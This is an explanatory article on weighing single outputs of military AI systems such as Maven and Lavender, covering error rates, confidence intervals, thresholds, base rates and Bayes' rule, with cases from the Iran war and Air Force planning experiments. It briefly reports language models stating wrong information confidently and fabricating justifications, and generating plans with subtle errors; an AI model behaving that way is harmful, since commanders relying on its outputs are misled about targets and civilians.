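# Error rates, confidence reports and audit trails as guides to how far a single military AI output can be trusted

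## Military AI outputs and what it means to weigh one

Armed forces use machine-learning software to find objects in imagery, score how likely people are to be fighters, propose targets, and write summaries and plans. An output is the software's result for a single case, and someone must decide how far to rely on it. Three kinds of evidence can inform that decision: error rates from tests or field use, the confidence figure the software attaches to the output, and an audit trail that links the output to the underlying data and reports.

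For example, a drone films a road at the edge of a town, and the software draws a box around one vehicle with the label "missile launcher". The vehicle may be a launcher, but it may also be a tanker lorry, a crane or a decoy. The officer at the screen cannot walk over and look. The label should be some evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, or there would be no point in running the software.

The United States has carried out strikes after detections of this sort. In February 2024 it hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, listed rocket launchers among them. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said computer vision had helped find the targets, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

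The weight of an output is how far it should move a commander's belief about the case. Suppose the officer would have put the chance of a launcher at 5 percent before the box appeared. A box that justifies raising that to 50 percent carries a lot of weight, while one that justifies raising it only to 6 percent carries hardly any. Weight differs from the belief the officer ends up with. A box that justifies raising the chance from 5 to 40 percent carries considerable weight, even though the vehicle is still more likely to be something else. Whether 40 percent is enough to act on depends on the law and what is at stake.

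To know whether the box was right, someone needs the ground truth, meaning what was really the case, established independently of the system. That can be hard to get even years later. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. The survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm, says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle. If there was an error, it was in treating the people in the vehicle as enemies, and a test of how well the software finds vehicles would not have caught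 it.

### From score to alert

An image detector is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers give it pictures in which people have already marked the launchers, trucks and trees, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the formula's answers agree with those labels as closely as it can manage. In use, the detector runs the pixel values from one patch of the video frame through the formula and arrives at a raw number, z, for "launcher". A common last step squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

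s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The confidence score, s, is 0.5 when z is 0, about 0.82 when z is 1.5, and about 0.95 when z is 3. It looks like a probability, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that 82 of every 100 patches with a score of 0.82 contain a launcher.

A threshold turns the score into an alert. Someone sets the threshold, and the display shows a box for every patch that scores above it. Suppose five vehicles on the road score 0.97, 0.82, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.31, and the real launchers are the ones at 0.97 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 marks both launchers and two ordinary vehicles. A threshold of 0.8 marks one launcher and one ordinary vehicle, and misses the other launcher. No setting catches both launchers without a false alarm. If the screen shows only the box, a vehicle that barely cleared the threshold looks the same as one that cleared it easily.

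The right threshold depends on how the output will be used. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress that Project Maven's engineers wanted models that would alert analysts the moment an object of interest appeared (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). A low threshold suits that purpose because a false alert wastes only a glance. The same detection deserves more suspicion once it reaches people further down the chain who treat it as a finding.

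### Kinds of output, and what counts as an error

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-written decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced many of these hand-written rules with patterns learned from data. Wood and colleagues also argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. An error rate for one type often doesn't apply to another either, because "wrong" means something different for each kind of output.

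The simplest output is a detection in an image, which indicates that an object of a certain type is at a certain place now. A detection can be a false alarm, or it can give a real object the wrong label or position. The system can also miss an object. A miss leaves nothing on the screen, so an officer who sees only the marked vehicles cannot tell how many others the system missed.

Scores for people are harder to check. Cameras can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so these scores estimate it from traces such as contacts and movements. Israel's Lavender is the best-known example. The ground truth depends on whether somebody decides that a cook, a police officer or a former member counts as a fighter. If the people who labelled the training examples defined "fighter" too broadly, a score can match the labels perfectly and still be wrong about the person.

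A fused target nomination combines several sources into one proposal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a hypothetical case in which software uses intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts to produce a ranked target list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. Such an entry combines four claims, any of which can be wrong: the object exists, it belongs to the enemy, it is still there, and few civilians are close by. If each claim were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81 percent of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since several of the claims may rest on the same photograph.

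Generated text can fail in even more ways. A language model that summarises twenty reports may invent a fact, leave out the one report that mattered, or turn "possible launcher" into "launcher". CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. Plans are harder to check because only parts of them are true or false. Staff can check whether the aircraft has enough fuel for the route, but they cannot check in the same way how the enemy will respond, which CSET treats as an uncertainty that no system can remove. They also never see how a rejected plan would have gone.

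One decision-support system may give different outputs to different users. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives three examples. An air defender sees incoming threats paired with units able to intercept them, a logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition, and a senior commander sees unusual enemy behaviour along with suggested responses.

### The Maven Smart System in the war on Iran

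The most widely known American system of this type is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, founded by the Pentagon in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. "Maven" is the wider programme, which includes the image-recognition models, and the Maven Smart System is the platform that gathers their results along with many other feeds. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

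A detection appears as a yellow box over satellite or drone video. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same platform. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. The platform also includes language-model tools that answer questions about documents. A former Maven official says these tools can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. The same person can therefore receive detections, nominations and generated text through one interface, though the ways each might be wrong have very little in common.

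Outsiders cannot easily tell which language model was used to produce a given wartime output. CSIS writes that Anthropic's Claude has powered these tools, but Common Dreams reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a federal court that a version of xAI's Grok inside Maven had enabled strikes on Iran.

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 with a joint American and Israeli attack. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. By 11 March the count had passed 5,500, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. It reached 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about one target every four minutes. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's conference remarks that the system's users grew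 from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September of that year.

These figures count strikes. The number of outputs that people reviewed and rejected must be larger, but nobody has published it. The strike rate also doesn't show how long anyone had to consider each target, since staffs build target lists before a war as well as during it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says the windows for review are "exceedingly small" (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), but the official statements don't include a figure in minutes.

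Official claims about speed also need some care. Stanley told Congress that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next page that the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said more modestly that AI tools can turn some processes of hours or days into seconds. The most likely reading is that searching and sorting take seconds, while the whole procedure still takes hours. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps is the source of the often-repeated comparison that 20 people with Maven did targeting work that required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison measures productivity and does not count wrong nominations.

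### What the software chose and what people chose

Accounts of the war differ on how much the software itself decided. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that AI played a major role in "selecting targets". Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reports that Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg the tools produce "points of interest" for analysts and make no targeting decisions. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven to identify points of interest. But the blogger Reece (2026) quotes a Washington Post passage in which anonymous sources say that Maven, with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

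People disagree partly because they mean different components. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists generating targets among Maven's core functions, but describes Claude as an add-on that helps the other modules work together and does not recommend targets. None of these accounts describes the software ordering a strike, and Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. "Selecting" accurately describes the software's role only if it means proposing and ranking targets. There is still a real difference between a hint about where to look and a ranked entry with coordinates. The spokesman had an interest in playing down the software's role, and the Post's sources, who describe a larger role, are anonymous.

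Human approval also comes in stages. In the process Defense One describes, a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, planners write the war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Each person works largely from what the last one passed on. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support software shapes the choice before it reaches the human. For example, an officer reviewing a ranked list can reject any entry but will not consider a site that was left off it. The number of proposals that people rejected in the Iran campaign would be good evidence of how carefully they weighed them, but the official statements do not give that number either.

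### Three questions about one mark

For the officer with the boxed vehicle, "can I trust this?" breaks down into questions that need different evidence.

Tests measure how often a system is wrong across a whole run of cases. Tech Brew cites US military testing, as of 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. That figure is two years old, and even a current one would describe the test objects as a group, so an officer could not use it to determine whether Maven had misidentified a particular vehicle.

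A confidence score indicates how sure the system is of a particular output. It can distinguish a vehicle identified at 0.97 from one identified at 0.55, whereas the overall error rate is the same for both. The score is useful only to the extent that such scores match how often the system is right.

Weighing an output includes checking what data it rests on. The box may come from video shot a minute ago or from a picture taken last month, and a nomination may draw on three independent sensors or on one old database entry that three systems have copied. US officials have blamed outdated intelligence for the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war. A high score doesn't correct an outdated record, and a system with an excellent test result will process an outdated file just as it would a current one.

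## How an error rate is measured and how precise it is

Testers measure how often a detector is wrong by running it on cases whose true answers they already know and counting the mistakes. The hard parts are choosing cases that resemble the ones it will be used on and knowing how far off the resulting percentage could be.

### From test cases to two rates

A team measuring the launcher detector's error rate first has to decide what counts as one case: a video frame, a vehicle or a whole flight. The choice changes the rate a lot. Stadelmann's *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* gives an example from industrial inspection, where a model is right on 95 percent of single pictures but some items need 30 pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on such an item is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5 percent. Similarly, a detector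 that is wrong on 5 percent of frames could make at least one mistake on most flights.

The next step is to collect test cases, which developers often do by holding back part of the data they gathered for training. Stadelmann points out that applying the result to new cases assumes they will resemble the training data. A careless split makes the result even less reliable. If frame 100 of a flight goes into training and frame 101 goes into the test, the detector is tested on an image almost identical to one it was trained on.

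Then someone has to establish the ground truth. On a test range, the team can park real launchers, tankers and decoys and write down where they are. With imagery from a real war, analysts usually label the pictures, and they make mistakes. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to be wrong 5 percent of the time. Mistakes that the analysts and the detector share are more worrying, because if both take a decoy for a launcher, the team records a correct detection.

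The team now runs the detector at a fixed threshold and compares its boxes with the labels. This requires a rule for what counts as a match. A common one is that the area shared by the detector's box and the true box must be at least half of the total area the two cover. In this invented test, the team used 100 launchers and 200 other vehicles:

| | Flagged as launcher | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
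| Launchers | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of launchers that the detector flagged, 85 out of 100, or 85 percent. The false positive rate is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flagged, 10 out of 200, or 5 percent. The chance that a particular box is right depends on both rates and on how common launchers are.

Overall accuracy, the number people quote most often, is 275 out of 300, or about 92 percent. It is the least useful of the three numbers because it depends on the mix of vehicles the team chose. A detector that never flagged anything would score 67 percent on this test, and 99 percent on a test where only one vehicle in 100 was a launcher.

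The false positive rate can also mislead if the non-targets are hard to count. A detector that scans whole frames examines thousands of patches of empty ground, and counting each one as a correct rejection would give almost any detector a very low false positive rate. Testers therefore often report false alarms per frame or per square kilometre instead.

### Moving the threshold

The 85 percent and the 5 percent belong to one threshold. The same detector, run on the same vehicles, might give these results at three settings:

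| Threshold | Launchers flagged (of 100) | Other vehicles flagged (of 200) | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 40 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 10 | 85% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 2 | 60% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold can only add boxes, so it never reduces either rate. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 finds ten more launchers but also produces 30 more false alarms. Engineers plot the two rates against each other for every possible threshold to get a ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar). Changing the threshold only moves a detector along its curve, while a better detector has a higher curve, meaning that it finds more launchers at the same false positive rate.

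This detector can reach 95 percent sensitivity at one threshold and a 1 percent false positive rate at another, but no threshold achieves both. A salesman could truthfully quote both figures, so a buyer needs to know the two rates at the threshold the unit will use. The team should also fix that threshold before the test. If it tries many thresholds and reports the one that happened to work best on these 300 vehicles, the detector will probably do worse on the next 300.

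### How far off the measured rate could be

Ten false alarms in 200 trials give a measured rate of 5 percent. Another 200 trials with vehicles of the same kind might have produced six false alarms, or 15. A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result.

The "exact" method calculates how likely the result would be at different true rates. In a test of 200 vehicles, a true rate of 9 percent would produce ten or fewer false alarms only about 2.5 percent of the time, and a true rate of 2.4 percent would produce ten or more only about 2.5 percent of the time. These two rates are the ends of the 95 percent interval, so the test puts the false alarm rate at 5 percent, plausibly anywhere from 2.4 to 9 percent. If testers computed such intervals for many tests, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. For the sensitivity, 85 out of 100,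 the interval runs from about 76 to 91 percent. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many trials.

A test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. One error in the 300 trials would have raised this upper bound to about 1.6 percent. After n error-free trials, the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. A team therefore needs about 3,000 error-free trials to support a claim of less than one error in 1,000.

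These intervals cover only the chance variation in which cases were sampled for the test, not errors from wrong labels or from test vehicles that look different from the enemy's.

### Why 200 frames are not 200 trials

The formulas also assume that the trials are independent, which is often false for military imagery. Suppose the 200 trials were frames from ten flights, with 20 frames per flight. Frames from one flight have the same light, weather and camera, and often show the same vehicles. If the detector mistakes a crane for a launcher in one frame, it will probably do so again in the next, and the team will count the same mistake many times.

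Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if frames from the same flight are no more alike than frames from different flights and 1 if they all give the same result. With m frames per flight, the effective sample size is

effective n = total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 200 frames, with 20 per flight and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the effective sample is about 30. A 5 percent error rate in 30 independent trials would be one or two errors. The upper end of the exact interval is 17 percent for one error and 22 percent for two. The upper end for a 5 percent error rate is therefore around 20 percent, compared with 9 percent in the naive calculation.

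More frames from the same flights add little precision. At this correlation (0.3), ten flights are worth at most about 33 independent trials (10 / 0.3), however many frames the team adds. Two frames from each of 100 flights would be worth about 154. A test report should therefore give the number of flights, sites and days as well as the number of images.

### What an average hides

An overall rate can be precise and still be the wrong number for tonight's mission. The 85 percent sensitivity might break down like this:

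| Condition | Launchers | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, camera looking steeply down | 60 | 58 | 97% | 88–100% |
| Clear day, shallow camera angle | 20 | 16 | 80% | 56–94% |
| Night | 12 | 8 | 67% | 35–90% |
| Snow | 8 | 3 | 38% | 9–76% |

A unit fighting in winter would care about the last row, and the average is almost no guide to it. The average was 85 percent largely because the team filmed mostly on clear days. The last row covers only eight launchers, which is far too few for a precise estimate. The detector might find three-quarters of the launchers in snow, or fewer than a tenth. Reporting by condition only helps if the team plans for it and collects enough cases in each condition that matters, including combinations such as snow at night.

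Error rates depend on the type of task as well as the weather. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception in models that handle both images and text, found that models with similar overall scores could have different strengths. Counting was especially weak, with accuracy ranging from 4.6 to 27.5 percent even as overall accuracy rose. An officer who asks such a model to count the vehicles in a photograph should want its score for counting.

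### Maven against human analysts

The public accuracy figures for Maven include few of these details. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, compares the 60 percent figure with the performance of human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, who identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time. It also reports that Maven's training data was skewed towards deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments.

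The gap is probably too wide to be chance. Even if the test had used only 50 independent objects for each side, the exact intervals would have been about 45 to 74 percent for the software and 71 to 93 percent for the analysts. But the summary omits the number of objects, the threshold and the false alarm rate. "Identified" most naturally means something like sensitivity, which a detector can raise by flagging more things. The 60 percent is still a reason to have a person check Maven's detections.

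Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older, higher figure. It cites a Defense One report that, a week into the first combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Telling a person from a building is easier than recognising a particular kind of military equipment, and the two figures may not measure the same thing, so the difference does not show that Maven got worse.

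More recent figures measure volume. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate. The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing results by object type and terrain. Carnegie Endowment podcast host Jon Bateman complained during the Iran war that the government won't say whether these systems work at all.

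### Plans with no single right answer

There is no known correct answer to compare a battle plan with, so the US Air Force has judged whether plans are usable. It did this in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build tools alongside military crews, who then worked through simulated problems.

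The first experiment, in 2025, covered the early step of deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how crews first worked without machine help and then tackled similar scenarios with the new tools. Decisions came seven times faster, and the tools produced three times as many valid solutions. Machine errors were "on par with human error". The crews had already practised by the time they got the tools, which is a weakness in the design. Letting half of them start with the tools would have separated the effect of the tools from the effect of practice.

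DASH 2 was about choosing a weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude, of the team behind the experiments, said the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans would have worked, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloudy weather. A planner could easily miss that when skimming ten plans that all look sensible.

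The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, again puts the software's accuracy on par with humans'. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems, or some 300 solutions per problem. The ten-flights problem applies here too. In one case the account describes, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, so one fault caused at least two-thirds of the invalid ones. Thousands of solutions that share a fault are poor evidence of how well the software will do on a new problem.

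DASH 3, in September 2025, moved on to fuller plans that had to account for fuel, timing, routes and supporting forces. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

I would be a mistake to read this as a general ranking of machines and planners.

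The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and the best of any group looks good partly through luck. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) lists further caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing data so its software could process it. Ohlund said none of the industry tools was ready for operational use, and that generating such plans is one of the 13 steps needed to produce an executable plan.

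Neither account gives the number of plans behind the 97 percent. If 29 of 30 plans were viable, the exact 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 83 percent to nearly 100, still far above 48 percent. So the best tool probably did beat these crews on these problems. But "viable" is a judgement on paper, since nobody carried out the plans against a real enemy, and a viable plan can still be a poor one.

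The 2026 experiments have not yet produced a comparable figure. In May the Air Force chained three kinds of tool so that one tool's output became the next one's input. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions and that the analysis was still under way. The percentage of usable plans from the whole chain would be more informative than a percentage for each tool, because a mistake at the first step can spoil everything after it. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a later experiment with problems that have "no perfect answer", but gives no figures for speed or validity.

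### Getting the same question right every time

A language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Testing a model once on each question can estimate its average accuracy, but it doesn't show how much its answers vary when a question is repeated.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran 18 models on them repeatedly. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. They solved every family when one success in four tries was enough, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between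 the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97 percent chance of being right on each independent try would get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The questions also aren't a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers kept only starting questions on which at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The scores therefore can't serve as error rates for military work, but the method would also work well for military tools. A team testing a tool that summarises intelligence reports could run each request several times with slight rewording and count how often the important facts change.

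Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did with text. Repetition is also a limited check, because an answer can be stable, and several models can agree on it, and still be wrong. In *HumanSightBench*, all eight models got the same 16 percent of the questions wrong in all three runs, before a newer model was added.

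### What test guidance asks for

The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 and NATO's of 2021 both called for testing a system within its defined uses throughout its life, but neither set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials.

Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a prototype can reach level 7 on the Pentagon's 1-to-9 scale for new technology by working in an operational environment, yet still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They quote a national commission on AI, which found that older test methods were "not sufficient" and that agencies lacked common metrics for trustworthiness.

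Their proposed replacement includes a requirement they call justified confidence. Testers would measure false positives, false negatives and the frequency of failures across a range of scenarios, including deliberate attempts to break the system. They would also test the system together with its human users. Officials would then decide whether the demonstrated error rate is tolerable for the intended use. An error rate of 5 percent might be acceptable for a recommendation but not for a system that controls a lethal weapon.

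This list is sensible, but it leaves out the sample size and the confidence interval. Without them, a reported error rate of 5 percent could mean a true rate of 2 percent or 20. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that a system may need thousands of simulated sorties, which fits the rule of three. Simulated sorties are cheap to run, but they all come from the same simulator. If the simulator renders snow badly, 3,000 runs without an error are no evidence that the detector works in real snow.

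## From a system's error rate to the probability that one output is right

A detector's sensitivity is the chance that it raises an alert when it examines a launcher. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the chance that the vehicle that triggered it is a launcher. These two probabilities can differ widely, depending on how common launchers are among the vehicles the detector examines.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 90 of the launchers and 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Of the 585 alerts the officer gets, only 90, about 15 percent, are right. The detector rarely misclassifies the other vehicles, but they outnumber launchers 99 to 1, so they cause most of the alerts.

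### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a count of vehicles. Write L for "the vehicle is a launcher", N for "it is something else" and A for "the detector raises an alert". The vertical bar means "given":

P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / P(A)

P(N | A) = P(A | N) × P(N) / P(A)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes P(A), the overall chance of an alert, and leaves

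P(L | A) / P(N | A) = [P(L) / P(N)] × [P(A | L) / P(A | N)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an alert is if the vehicle is a launcher than if it isn't, which for this detector is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Chance that an alert is right |
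|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 18 to 19 | 49% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18 to 9 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

The same alert from the same detector can be probably wrong or almost certainly right, depending on the base rate. As a quick check, Matthews (2025) suggests that a positive result is probably wrong if the test's error rates are higher than the base rate. An alert from this detector is equally likely to be right or wrong at a base rate of 1 in 19, or 5.3 percent, which is close to the detector's false positive rate.

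According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, a police facial recognition system in Wales flagged 2,470 people as potential criminals, and 2,297 of those flags, or 93 percent, were wrong. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 innocent people, the false positive rate would have been only 2.3 percent.

The rule also applies when the detector gives no alert. This happens for 10 percent of launchers and 95 percent of other vehicles, so the likelihood ratio for "no alert" is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. At a base rate of 10 percent, a vehicle that draws no alert has about a 1 percent chance of being a launcher. At a base rate of 50 percent, the chance is still nearly 10 percent, so the lack of an alert is a poor reason to treat the vehicle as safe to drive past.

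Changing the threshold changes the likelihood ratio. The detector that the invented team tested on 300 vehicles had a ratio of 4.75 at a threshold of 0.3, 17 at 0.5 and 60 at 0.8, so an alert is stronger evidence at a higher threshold. However, the ratio of 60 is based on only two false alarms and could easily be far off. The ratio of 18 is also uncertain. If the 5 percent false positive rate has the interval worked out earlier, 2.4 to 9 percent, an alert at a base rate of 10 percent could be right roughly 50 to 80 percent of the time, even with the sensitivity fixed at 90 percent.

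The base rate is usually harder to estimate than the error rates. A test can't provide it, because the testers choose how many launchers to put on the range. It has to come from intelligence about the area or from earlier alerts that someone checked on the ground, and it changes whenever the enemy moves or the unit points its drone somewhere else. An officer who films only a suspected hiding place raises the base rate, if the suspicion is well founded.

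### Combining several sensors

The same arithmetic can combine evidence from several sensors. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applied it to telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, using an invented system with four sources. One is a radio query that friendly aircraft are more likely to answer. These are the likelihood ratios when all four sources point towards an enemy:

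| Indication | Chance if hostile | Chance if friendly | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply to the radio query | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.25 |
| Recognition sensor indicates hostile | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Human observer reports hostile | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Data network reports hostile | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 |

The likelihood ratios of the four indications multiply to 270. If 10 percent of unknown aircraft are hostile, the probability that this one is hostile is 97 percent. If only 1 percent are, the probability is 73 percent, so identifying an aircraft as hostile would be wrong more than a quarter of the time even when all four indications match.

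A failure to identify an aircraft can also be evidence. In Ralston's example, the network fails to identify 75 percent of hostile aircraft but only 25 percent of friendly ones, so an "unidentified" result triples the odds that the aircraft is hostile. The human observer fails equally often with both, so the same result from the observer does not change those odds.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources err independently. Ralston notes that the network may be passing on an earlier visual sighting, in which case the calculation counts some of the evidence twice.

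### Two formal meanings of weight

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers, defined the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. A convenient unit from the codebreaking work is the deciban:

weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

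An alert with a likelihood ratio of 18 counts for about 12.6 decibans of evidence, and the absence of an alert from the same detector counts for about −9.8. On the same scale, prior odds based on a 10 percent base rate are −9.5 decibans, so an alert brings the total to about +3, or odds of 2 to 1. An output that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true counts for zero, even if the system displays a high score.

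In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" differently, to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Suppose an alert puts the chance of a launcher at 67 percent, and then a sharper photograph showing what looks like a fuel tank lowers it to 30 percent. The photograph has negative weight in Good's sense for the claim that this is a launcher, but it adds to the weight of the officer's estimate in Keynes's sense.

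A commander needs both. Suppose a unit has checked 300 alerts in one valley and found 200 right, and has checked three in the next valley and found two right. The best simple estimate of the chance that a new alert is right is 67 percent in both valleys. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of correct alerts runs from 61 to 72 percent in the first valley and from 9 to 99 percent in the second. One more wrong alert would lower the estimate to 50 percent in the second valley but barely change it in the first. If the base rates are also the same, Good's measure gives alerts in the two valleys the same weight, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

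Keynes's weight isn't enough on its own either. If a detector tested on 100,000 vehicles has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, there is plenty of evidence about its performance, but that evidence shows that its alerts are nearly worthless. Keynes's weight also has no agreed unit. The number of independent checked cases is a rough substitute, but it doesn't reflect how closely those cases resemble the one at hand.

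### False positives and false discoveries

At a base rate of 1 percent, the example detector has a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false discovery rate of 85 percent. The false positive rate is the 495 false alarms divided by the 9,900 ordinary vehicles, and the false discovery rate is the same 495 false alarms divided by the 585 alerts.

It is easy to confuse a system's error rate with the probability that one of its outputs is wrong. According to Language Log's *Steven D. Levitt*, few statistical terms are more misleading than "false positive rate", because a rate of 10 percent sounds as though 10 percent of positive results are false. The rate instead predicts how many false alarms a given number of non-targets will produce. According to *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009), a 5 percent rate applied to 1,000 non-targets should produce about 50 false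 alarms. That number stays the same whether the area also contains 500 real targets or none.

### The 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scores people as likely fighters, shows why it matters which rate a number describes. Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and made what the army regarded as "errors" in about 10 percent of cases.

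The 10 percent comes from a manual check described in the full text, which also appears as the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90 percent of the selections correct. Because the sample contained only people the system had selected, the 10 percent is a false discovery rate.

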